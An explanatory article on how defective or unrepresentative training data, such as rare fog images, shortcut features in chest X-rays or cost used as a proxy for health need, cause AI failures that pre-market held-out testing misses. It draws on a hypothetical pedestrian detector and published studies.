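# Training-data risk in AI safety assessment: how defective or unrepresentative data cause failures that pre-market testing misses

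## Training data, deployment conditions and pre-market testing

Training-data risk is the possibility that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will cause harm because of a fault in the examples it learned from. Engineers build a machine-learning system by collecting examples, attaching the right answer to each, and adjusting the system until its answers mostly match, rather than by writing its rules line by line as in ordinary software. The system may then do very well on material like the examples and badly on anything else. Makers and regulators try to catch such weaknesses before a product goes on sale, but their tests often come from the same pool of examples, so they miss any condition the pool lacks. More broadly, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance,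 according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

### A pedestrian detector

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a camera-based pedestrian detector for cars. A neural network (a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters) marks each person it finds in the camera's images, and the car brakes if someone is in its path. The company trains the network on 1,000,000 images, of which 2,000 (0.2%) show fog. In the region where its customers drive, 3% of what the camera films is foggy. After training, the detector's miss rate, the share of pedestrians present that it fails to detect, is 1% in clear air and 30% in fog.

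The fog share is nevertheless realistic. In *BDD100K* (2020), a large driving dataset, 181 of roughly 88,400 images with a weather tag show fog, which is also 0.2%. The miss rates are further from published results. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five research detectors on clear daytime images only. The detectors' precision score for people fell by 9% to 13% in fog and by 35% to 49% at night. That score combines misses with false alarms, so it can't be converted into a miss rate. In clear weather, the same detectors missed 41% to 55% of the labelled people. The imaginary product is much better than these detectors at finding people in clear weather, but its performance drops much more in fog.

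SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator, is a real system that resembles the imaginary detector more closely. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published it with a complete written safety argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK's radar picks out an object that the car will hit within four seconds, and its neural network then judges from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. The developers allowed it to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The imaginary detector easily meets that limit in clear air but misses far more than 7% in fog.

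### Training, validation and test sets

A label is the answer that someone, usually a person, attaches to an example. Here it is a box drawn around each pedestrian in the image, or no box if the road is empty. Training adjusts the parameters, written θ, to make the average error over all N training images as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/N) × Σ loss( f_θ(x_i), y_i )

In this formula, x_i is an image, y_i is its label, f_θ(x_i) is the network's output, and the loss grows as the output gets further from the label. Every image has the same weight in the average, so the 2,000 fog images together have one five-hundredth of the total weight.

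Developers need images that were not used in training to find out whether training worked. The definitions in the European Union's AI Act, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, follow engineering usage. Developers use training data to fit the system's learnable parameters. They use validation data to evaluate the trained system and to tune settings that training does not learn, such as how long training runs. Testing data are used in an independent evaluation to confirm that the system performs as expected before it goes on the market.

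The network gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the car reacts only if the score passes a threshold, which developers often choose using validation data. With a lower threshold, the car misses fewer people but brakes unnecessarily more often.

A test set can be independent, in that none of its images were used in training, and still come from the same cameras, roads and months as the training images. The company in the example takes its test set from the same collection as its training images, so foggy images make up about 0.2% of the test set too.

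### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution describes how often each kind of input and each kind of answer occurs. Distribution shift occurs when the data a system receives in use follow a different distribution from its training data, a definition that *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives for cameras on drones. For an image x and its correct answer y, p(x) is how common each image is, p(y) is how common each answer is, and p(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the image. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, classify shifts by which of these quantities changes.

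**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, fog changes how a person looks in an image, but the correct label is still "person". Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Among the causes they list are blurred cameras, more rain or fog than the designers allowed for, unbalanced data collection, and cars imported to Britain that were designed for American roads.

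The fog example is a special case of this, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists as sub-population shift. The same kinds of image appear in training and in use, but in different proportions. If p_i is the distribution within slice i (a subset of the data that shares a condition, such as all images taken in fog), then training images follow Σ α_i p_i(x, y) and images on the road follow Σ β_i p_i(x, y), where α_i and β_i are the slice's shares of each. For fog, α is 0.002 and β is 0.03, so fog is fifteen times as common on the road as in training, though it looks the same in both. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a harsher case, in which a system trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to classify cartoons of them, and the new condition's share of the training data is zero.

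**Label shift** is a change in how common each outcome is, p(y), while the probability of an image given the outcome, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose the company collects its images mostly on motorways and sells the detector to people who drive in town centres. Pedestrians become far more common, but each pedestrian looks much as before.

The correct interpretation of an ambiguous image changes with how common each class is. Suppose pedestrians and signposts are equally likely to appear as a certain blurred upright shape. If half of these objects are pedestrians, the shape has a 50% probability of being a person. If one in ten is a pedestrian, the probability is 10%, even though the image is identical. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) therefore marks p(y|x), the probability of a class given the input, as changing under this kind of shift as well. The three kinds of shift are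 named for what changed first, and a real deployment can show all three at once.

**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and answer, p(y|x). In its pure form, the images do not change. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. If a regulator decided that people standing on electric scooters count as pedestrians, existing images of them would need new labels. Training on more images with the old labels would only reinforce the old definition. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* rates concept shift the hardest kind of shift, because no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the right answer.

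### Operating domain, hazard and risk

Whether a shift matters for safety depends on the system's operational design domain, the stated conditions (place, weather, light, users) in which the maker intends it to work. Borg and colleagues deliberately kept SMIRK's domain narrow: single-lane rural asphalt, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and clear daytime weather. The imaginary company's stated domain covers every public road in the region, including in fog.

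A stated domain is a description in words, and the data have to match it. Coverage is the extent to which the data contain enough examples of each condition in the domain. Nobody can list every driving situation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, so developers have to decide which ones are essential and test those. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, adds that the boundaries engineers set for a whole system do not always match the boundaries of its data. For example, the word "fog" in the company's brochure includes a bank of sea fog at dusk, but its 2,000 fog images might all show thin morning mist.

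A hazard is a state of affairs that can lead to harm. SMIRK's developers identified two hazards: the system misses a pedestrian, or it brakes hard for something that is not one. They judged a miss more severe, but noted that the driver can still brake after a miss and can do nothing when the car stops by itself. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The risk in fog therefore depends on how often people step out in front of cars there and how fast the cars are going, as well as the 30% miss rate.

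A wrong output also does not always cause harm. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), on highly automated driving, distinguishes errors of the network from failures of the whole vehicle, and notes that many errors never become failures. SMIRK processes ten images a second, so it may detect a pedestrian in one frame after missing them in the previous one. Its network is therefore required to detect a pedestrian within 80 metres in at least four of five consecutive frames, in 99% of such sequences. Using several frames helps when errors are scattered, but it helps less in fog, which affects all five frames.

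### Routes to market

Pre-market assessment means the hazard analysis, testing and approval steps that a maker completes before selling a product. Products usually reach the market by one of three routes, which differ in how much of this work an outsider checks.

In the European Union, authorities must approve a vehicle as meeting the applicable standards before anyone may market it. In the United States, the maker certifies its own vehicles and needs no approval, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, has written that a maker may in appropriate situations rely on engineering judgment or computer simulation instead of a physical test, provided it takes due care.

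The remaining route requires no approval. According to NHTSA (2016), vehicle equipment that falls outside the American federal standards needs no certification, but the maker must offer a remedy if the regulator later finds a safety defect. This route matters for AI because ETSC's comparison lists no American federal standard for automated driving systems.

### What counts as a training-data failure

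A training-data failure is one that would not have occurred if the maker had trained the same system on different, obtainable data. Researchers make a similar counterfactual comparison when they trace a model's behaviour back to its data. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) defines the influence of a group of training images by how an image generator would behave if the group had been absent. Retraining the generator without the group gives the reference answer, but this takes so much computation that the paper proposes a less demanding approximation.

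To test whether a lack of fog images caused the pedestrian detector's failure, engineers would add such images to the training data, retrain the detector, and replay the footage from the day of the failure, keeping the camera, code and threshold the same. Training involves some randomness, so two runs on identical data can disagree about a pedestrian near the detection threshold. The miss rate over many foggy scenes is therefore more reliable evidence than any single miss.

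This definition depends largely on what counts as "obtainable", which is a matter of judgment. The company could have sent its cars out on foggy mornings, but it could not have filmed children running in front of moving cars in fog. Hodge and colleagues note that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect, and assessors can reasonably disagree about what counts as too expensive.

Other causes can produce the same missed pedestrian:

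- **Sensor limits.** In dense enough fog a pedestrian leaves no trace in the recorded image. No collection of labelled images would help, though a radar or a lower speed might.
- **Programming faults.** Hodge and colleagues mention a module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) keeps training data apart from the training process, and 95% of the practitioners who answered its survey had met training-data faults, more than for any other category.
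- **Limits of the learning method.** The data may contain a rare traffic sign and the network may still fail to learn it, because the developers picked the training settings that gave the best overall score. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) likewise separates limitations that better data or training can often fix from those inherent in neural networks.
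- **Use outside the stated domain.** If a driver relied on SMIRK in fog, the fault would lie with the use, or with whoever failed to prevent it. The counterfactual alone would misfile this case, since fog images might well have saved the pedestrian. One has to ask first whether the conditions were inside the domain.

Badly set thresholds are the hardest to tell apart from poor data, because both can show up as a detector that misses people in fog. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) changed only the threshold of a finished detector. On real photographs of traffic in bad weather, using one threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog, against a target of 20%. A threshold set for fog alone brought misses just under the target but added some false alarms. Anyone who had blamed the training data for the shortfall would have chosen a harder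 fix than changing the threshold.

At night, by contrast, a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects. Adjusting it to bring the miss rate back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to act on. The threshold alone therefore did not explain the failure, and the experiment does not show whether the data, the camera or the network was responsible.

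A perception failure often has several causes. Czarnecki and Salay list seven sources of uncertainty in machine perception, including the definition of the concept, the sensors and the labels, and show how one affects another. For example, a vague definition of "pedestrian" makes labellers disagree and leaves developers unsure which scenes to collect. Suppose the hypothetical car hits someone in fog. The fog degraded the image, the training data included few similar images, and the developers chose the detection threshold using mostly clear validation images. More fog data, a lower threshold or a second sensor might each have prevented the collision. The collision is a training-data failure under the definition even if the other remedies would also have worked.

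## How defects in the data become errors in the model

The average error that training minimises is a sum over slices, each weighted by α_i, its share of the training data:

E_train(θ) = Σ α_i × E_i(θ)

Here E_i(θ) is the average error within slice i. On the road, the weights are the shares β_i instead, so fog's weight rises from 0.002 to 0.03 in the imaginary pedestrian detector example.

Suppose some adjustment to the parameters would halve the miss rate in fog but slightly raise it in clear air:

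| | Misses in fog | Misses in clear air | Average at 0.2% fog (training) | Average at 3% fog (in use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 1% | 1.06% | 1.87% |
| After | 15% | 1.05% | 1.08% | 1.47% |

The adjustment raises the training average by about 0.02 percentage points, so training rejects it, although it would lower misses in use by about 0.40 points. The balance tips once fog makes up 0.33% of the training images. With about 3,300 foggy images in its million instead of 2,000, the company would have got the better detector. (These figures treat the miss rate as the error that training minimises, and assume that foggy and clear images contain equally many pedestrians.)

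Large networks often avoid this trade-off during training but still fail on rare conditions. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a network with enough parameters can fit its training data perfectly, with error close to zero even in the rare slices. The poor results appear on new examples. A detector could get all 2,000 foggy training images right and still miss 30% of pedestrians in new foggy images, because the training set showed too few of the ways fog can look. A rare condition can therefore have too little weight in the average or too few examples to learn from, and increasing its weight fixes only the first problem.

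### Missing and rare conditions

If a condition is absent from the training data, it has zero weight in the training objective, so training does not limit the model's error there. The model's behaviour in that condition depends on what it learned from other conditions, and may still be good.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured how much a group's share of the training data affects a model's performance on that group. They started with models trained on a random part of each dataset, then trained them further (fine-tuned them) on sets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. A skin-lesion classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the fine-tuning set contained none of them, but a chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning set included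 any. The starting models had probably seen some members of every group, so the experiment may understate the effect of leaving a group out.

The benefit of giving a group a larger share of the data correlated with how far apart the model placed the groups in its internal representation, the list of numbers into which a network converts each image before giving an answer. How rare the group had been in the earlier training, how badly the model did on it at first, and how unbalanced its labels were did not predict which groups would benefit. A detector that represents a person in fog much like a person in clear air needs few foggy images, but their share matters a great deal if it represents the two very differently. A count of foggy images therefore can't show by itself how dangerous a shortage is.

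### Wrong and inconsistent labels

Training fits the model to its labels, including the wrong ones. With the usual loss functions, the confidence score that minimises the loss for a given kind of image is the fraction of those images that carry the label. If labellers leave out 5% of the bounding boxes at random, that score falls to about 0.95 for a clearly visible pedestrian, and a car with a threshold of 0.5 still reacts.

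Systematic errors do more harm. Suppose labellers overlook 60% of the people who appear only faintly in fog. The best score for such a person is then 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the detector finds none of these people, even though the labellers found 40% of them.

Some labels are absurd. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found an X-ray of a skull annotated with lung diseases in PadChest, a widely used Spanish collection of chest X-rays. One such image among 160,000 hardly matters, but labelling rules that differ between sources matter more because the model can learn the difference.

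Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Their software labelled Mount Sinai images as pneumonia whenever the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. Mount Sinai's patients were also sicker, and many were too unstable to leave the ward for a scan. Together these differences produced a pneumonia rate of 34.2% at Mount Sinai, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A model could therefore predict the label quite well by recognising which hospital an image came from.

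### Shortcuts

A model has learned a shortcut when it uses a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the world. Zech and colleagues showed how much a shortcut can contribute to a good test result. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

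A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The same network scored 0.805 when tested on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, scored 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, although most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

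The pooled network did no worse in Indiana than within either of its training hospitals, so these figures mainly show an inflated test score. To test whether the shortcut also harmed the model, the researchers assembled five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with the same overall pneumonia rate. When both systems had a rate of 5%, the internal AUC was 0.739 and the Indiana AUC was 0.732. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

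The first COVID-19 detectors were trained on even worse data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical training set: 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Models trained on this set lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images, which seemed fairer, also did badly on the rebuilt set.

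The researchers then took one positive and one negative image and swapped the markers that show the patient's left or right side. The positive image's marker raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. Neither simpler networks nor a stricter definition of a positive case improved generalisation. Some of the shortcuts, such as the patient's position, also worked at the new hospitals, so even the remaining half of the performance was partly spurious.

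A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tested datasets for shortcuts using networks built to respond to a single kind of cue. The networks could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets may still contain other shortcuts.

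Doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on drains to detect the condition finds patients who have already been diagnosed and may miss untreated ones. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier model whose AUC for collapsed lung was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. In their own test of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and reports, the two figures were much closer, at 0.840 and 0.812. They still interpret the way the model's confidence rises in its later layers as a sign of a shortcut, but this is weaker evidence than a large gap in AUC. Their drain tags were also unreliable. Of five images they inspected by eye, three were tagged "no drain" but visibly contained one.

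Training tends to find shortcuts first because they are often simpler than the real signal. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for a small network on a task where the correct answer depends on a combination of two features, but a single spurious feature predicts it most of the time. Once the simple feature gives the right answer on most training examples, those examples contribute little error, so training does little to make the network learn anything harder.

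### Outdated data

Data that were accurate when collected can become wrong as the world changes. A slice's share of real driving, β, may grow while its share of the training set, α, stays fixed. If few people rode electric scooters when the company filmed its roads, the detector has the same problem with them as with fog, and the problem grows each year as more people ride them, even though the product stays the same. Concept shift can also make the old labels wrong.

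Mixing old and new data can also create a shortcut. The NIH images in the COVID-19 study dated from 1992 to 2015 and the negative Spanish images from 2009 to 2017, before the disease existed, so every negative image was older than every positive one. DeGrave and colleagues note that imaging techniques may have changed between the two periods, in which case a model could partly diagnose COVID-19 by recognising newer equipment.

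### Proxy labels

Sometimes a label is accurate but measures the wrong thing. American health systems have used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care to people with complex needs. Its developers trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, because insurance records contain costs but no single measure of need.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until this gap closed would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

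The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both races. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. Predicted cost therefore understated Black patients' need for care relative to White patients'. Removing race from the inputs had not prevented this bias, and more records of the same kind would only have made the cost predictions more precise.

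Obermeyer and colleagues also ran the test that defines a training-data failure: they trained new models in the same way on the same hospital's records and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The hospital already had the data for this better label.

Choosing a label this way requires someone to suspect the first one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returned to the health-cost case and compared candidate labels using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. Its method identified the less biased label from that sample. This would let developers check a proxy label before they build the full model, but they would still have to think of an alternative to compare it with.

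### Remedies during training

**Reweighting** multiplies the error on selected examples. If each of the company's foggy images counts fifteen times, fog makes up about 3% of the training average, as it does on the road, and training makes the adjustment it previously didn't. The company doesn't need new images, but the network still learns about fog only from the existing ones.

**Worst-group training** replaces the average with the error of the worst slice:

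minimise over θ: max_i E_i(θ)

This method alone changes little in a large network, because the network already fits every group in its training data. Sagawa and Hashimoto made it work by adding stronger regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit the training examples, for instance by stopping training early. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on a language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

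Both methods require developers to know the slices and tag every image, so neither works for conditions nobody has thought of. Some newer methods don't need tags. When developers fit a simple classifier to a pretrained model's features, it favours the features that vary most, whether or not they are relevant. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) rescales the features to vary equally and reports better results on standard shortcut benchmarks. Accuracy still needs to improve a lot, at least on language tasks. In a preliminary test on online comments, *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports 69.0% accuracy for the worst-served group, 1.4 points above the next-best method tested.

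Rebalancing can also be pointless or even counterproductive. Alloula and colleagues found groups that gained nothing from a larger share of the training data. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained networks to tell whether the sum of a list of numbers was odd or even. A shortcut, checking only whether the largest number was odd, gave the right answer in some examples. Raising the share of those examples from 50% to 90% made the larger networks more likely to learn the true rule. The proposed explanation is that the networks quickly mastered the examples where the shortcut worked, after which only the exceptions drove further learning. This is a toy problem, and the chest X-ray results suggest the opposite, so the finding is a poor reason to leave real data unbalanced.

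**Adding data** reduces the shortage directly. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that changing the network's design had made little difference, while better data had made a large one. The article also recommends that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases, so that the model cannot infer the diagnosis by recognising the hospital.

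When real examples are scarce, developers can generate synthetic ones. *RoentMod* (2025) introduces a tool that adds signs of a disease to an existing chest X-ray without changing the patient or the hospital. A model that relies only on features that identify the hospital gives both versions the same score, so comparing the scores can expose this shortcut, and training on the pairs can weaken it. But synthetic data can also introduce new shortcuts. If the same generator produced every foggy image in a training set, a detector might learn that generator's artifacts and still fail in real fog.

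### Larger pretrained models

Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge and varied dataset. That dataset presumably includes plenty of fog, so one might expect the company's shortage of fog data to stop mattering.

Some evidence supports this. *ConceptScope* (2025) found that, across 34 image classifiers, those with higher accuracy in the most common settings also tended to do better in the rarest. For pathology foundation models, which turn tissue images into features for cancer diagnosis, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness to differences between hospitals.

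The same pathology work shows that scale has not removed the problem. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, tested 20 foundation models and found robustness deficits in all of them. Their robustness index measures how much tissue and cancer type, rather than the hospital of origin, determine which images a model treats as similar. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified clearly malignant tissue as healthy because the sample came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples.

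General-purpose models have had similar trouble. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images, including OpenAI's o4-mini. On newly generated images containing a misleading cue, they scored 31 to 50 percentage points lower than on images without one. Fine-tuning on many different misleading cues helped, even with cues the models had not seen in training, but changing the prompt did not. However, the more of these images the training set contained, the worse the models did on ordinary ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be different for newer ones.

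*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that a model can also record the hospital in its features without using it to diagnose. The review describes an attempt to remove that information from one pathology model. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, close to guessing, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The diagnosis evidently did not need the hospital information, even though pretraining had left it in the features. Removing it took an extra step, which developers can take only for a cue they have already identified.

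## Why a held-out test set misses the same defects

Developers usually pick the test set at random from the data they have collected and hold it out of training. This gives a fair estimate of performance on new data from the same source, but the test set then has the same shortage of fog, the same shortcuts and the same labelling habits as the training set.

Suppose the company selling the imaginary pedestrian detector will release it only if it misses at most 1.5% of pedestrians. Its test set has 10,000 images with one pedestrian in each, and 20 of the images show fog. The detector misses about 100 pedestrians in clear air and 6 in fog. Its overall miss rate is 1.06%, so the company releases the detector. On the road, where 3% of images are foggy, the miss rate rises to 1.87%, which is over the limit. Fog causes about 6% of the misses in the test but about 48% in use.

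A larger test set from the same collection would not help. With 10,000 images, the company already knows the overall miss rate in that collection to within about 0.2 percentage points. A million images would make that estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't be the miss rate on the road. The right way to estimate the road rate is to measure the miss rate in each slice and weight it by that slice's share of real driving. But six misses in 20 fog images are compatible with a fog miss rate anywhere from 12% to 54%. The estimate for the road therefore runs from 1.3% to 2.6%, so the company still can't tell whether the detector meets the limit.

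### What a small slice can show

If the detector missed 30% of pedestrians in fog, anyone who looked at the 20 fog images separately would almost certainly notice a problem, because the detector would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding all 20. A smaller problem is easier to overlook, since a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians in fog, five times its miss rate in clear air, would find all 20 about 36% of the time.

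In general, a detector with miss rate p gets through n independent cases without a miss with probability (1 − p)^n. For n = 20, this probability falls to 5% when p is 13.9%. A perfect result on 20 images therefore rules out only miss rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. To rule out rates above 1%, the company needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

which means 299 cases without a miss. If the detector misses one, the requirement rises to 473 cases.

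If 0.2% of images show fog, a random test set would need about 150,000 images to include 299 foggy ones. Once a coverage table (a count of examples for each condition) has shown the shortage, filming in fog is cheaper. But fog is only one condition. Five kinds of weather, four of light and three of road make 60 combinations, which would need 17,940 images at 299 each.

The formula also assumes independent cases, but consecutive video frames are not independent. At SMIRK's ten images a second, 300 frames cover half a minute, perhaps of one pedestrian in one bank of fog. If the detector finds her in one frame, it will probably find her in the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames in each clip and ρ is the correlation between results within a clip. With ten clips of 30 frames and a correlation of 0.8, the 300 frames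 count as about 12 independent cases.

### Leakage between training and test data

When developers randomly assign individual video frames to the training and test sets, almost every test frame has a near-identical neighbour in the training set. The detector can then score well by memorising that street and that pedestrian. This is a form of leakage, in which a flaw in how researchers collect, process or divide their data gives the model an advantage it won't have in use.

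Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews of published research and found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They distinguish eight types, from having no test set at all to putting images of the same patient in both the training and test sets. They also re-examined studies that predicted civil wars and found that correcting the leakage eliminated the apparent advantage of complex models over logistic regression, a much older method. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The cases come from existing reviews rather than a representative sample, so they show that leakage is widespread but not what share of research it affects.

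Developers can prevent this kind of leakage by splitting the data by whole drives, patients or hospitals. The test then measures performance on new drives, which is closer to what the company needs to know. But if none of those drives went through thick fog, the test doesn't measure performance in thick fog. Kapoor and Narayanan also count such an unrepresentative test set as leakage, because it makes the score too optimistic.

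### Models that tie on the test set and differ in use

Even a test set without leakage can fail to separate a good model from a bad one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models may behave quite differently under other conditions.

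In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images they performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The models varied less on images altered in other ways, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points on brightened images. A model's ordinary test score did little to predict its accuracy on the altered images.

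The performance of ten models that detect diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability differed clearly on the fifth, missing type.

These classifiers are now old, but the problem comes from the test rather than from any particular network. If the random seed determines whether a detector works in fog, the training data did not determine that behaviour and the test data did not check it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check for a specific behaviour the application needs, but the company would have to know that fog was worth testing.

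### When the ordinary test score is a good guide

There is also good evidence that ordinary test scores can predict performance on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. When plotted on rescaled axes, the two often rose together along a nearly straight line. The line accounted for 99% of the variation among 790 models tested on small photographs with artificial fog, and for 98% on satellite images taken years after the training images. Old and new kinds of model fell on the same line, as did models trained on more or less data. In these cases, developers who improved the ordinary score could expect better results on the shifted data as well.

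This is consistent with the results of D'Amour and colleagues. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, while the 50 models in D'Amour and colleagues' study had almost the same ordinary score, so the line could not predict differences between them.

Even when accuracy on familiar and shifted data follows a straight line, models usually do worse on the shifted data. Developers need the line's slope and height to work out how much worse. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes predicting shifted performance from the familiar score and the parameters of the fitted line. To fit the line for fog, the company would need labelled images of fog, which its test set lacks.

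For some shifts in the data, a model's accuracy on familiar images does not reliably predict its accuracy on new ones. Miller and colleagues tested models on tissue images from a hospital that was absent from the training data and that stained and photographed its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar images scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new ones. The relation was also weak for some artificial changes, such as random noise added to every pixel.

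Shortcuts are a common reason the relation fails. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting a model's performance on shifted data. The methods failed on datasets whose slices involved a strong spurious correlation, but worked reasonably well on slices without one.

A model that relies on a shortcut can even have a higher average score than one that relies on it less. In a text-classification experiment from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a model trained in the standard way scored 87.0% when a cue pointed to the right answer and 57.4% when it pointed to the wrong one. A model trained to prefer features whose relation to the label stays stable scored 72.6% and 67.1% in the same two conditions. Averaged equally over these conditions and a third without the cue, the standard model scored higher, at 73.4% against 70.4%, so a developer who looked only at the average would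 choose it.

### Slices that nobody has labelled

Separate scores for each slice would expose this, but only for slices that someone has recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines groups of cases hidden inside a broader label. A model for finding hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and missed 1.9% of fractures overall. It missed 10% of the subtle fractures, but this emerged only when a radiologist sorted the test images by fracture type. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so they had little effect on the overall figure, and the 10% estimate is imprecise.

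The large gap in AUC between collapsed lungs with and without chest drains comes from the same study. The overall AUC of 0.87 did not reveal this gap because about 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain.

A radiologist found the gap by reviewing the model's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. This approach works only if the pattern is visible and common enough to notice. Labelling subgroups in advance is more systematic, but whoever draws up the list can leave out an important one.

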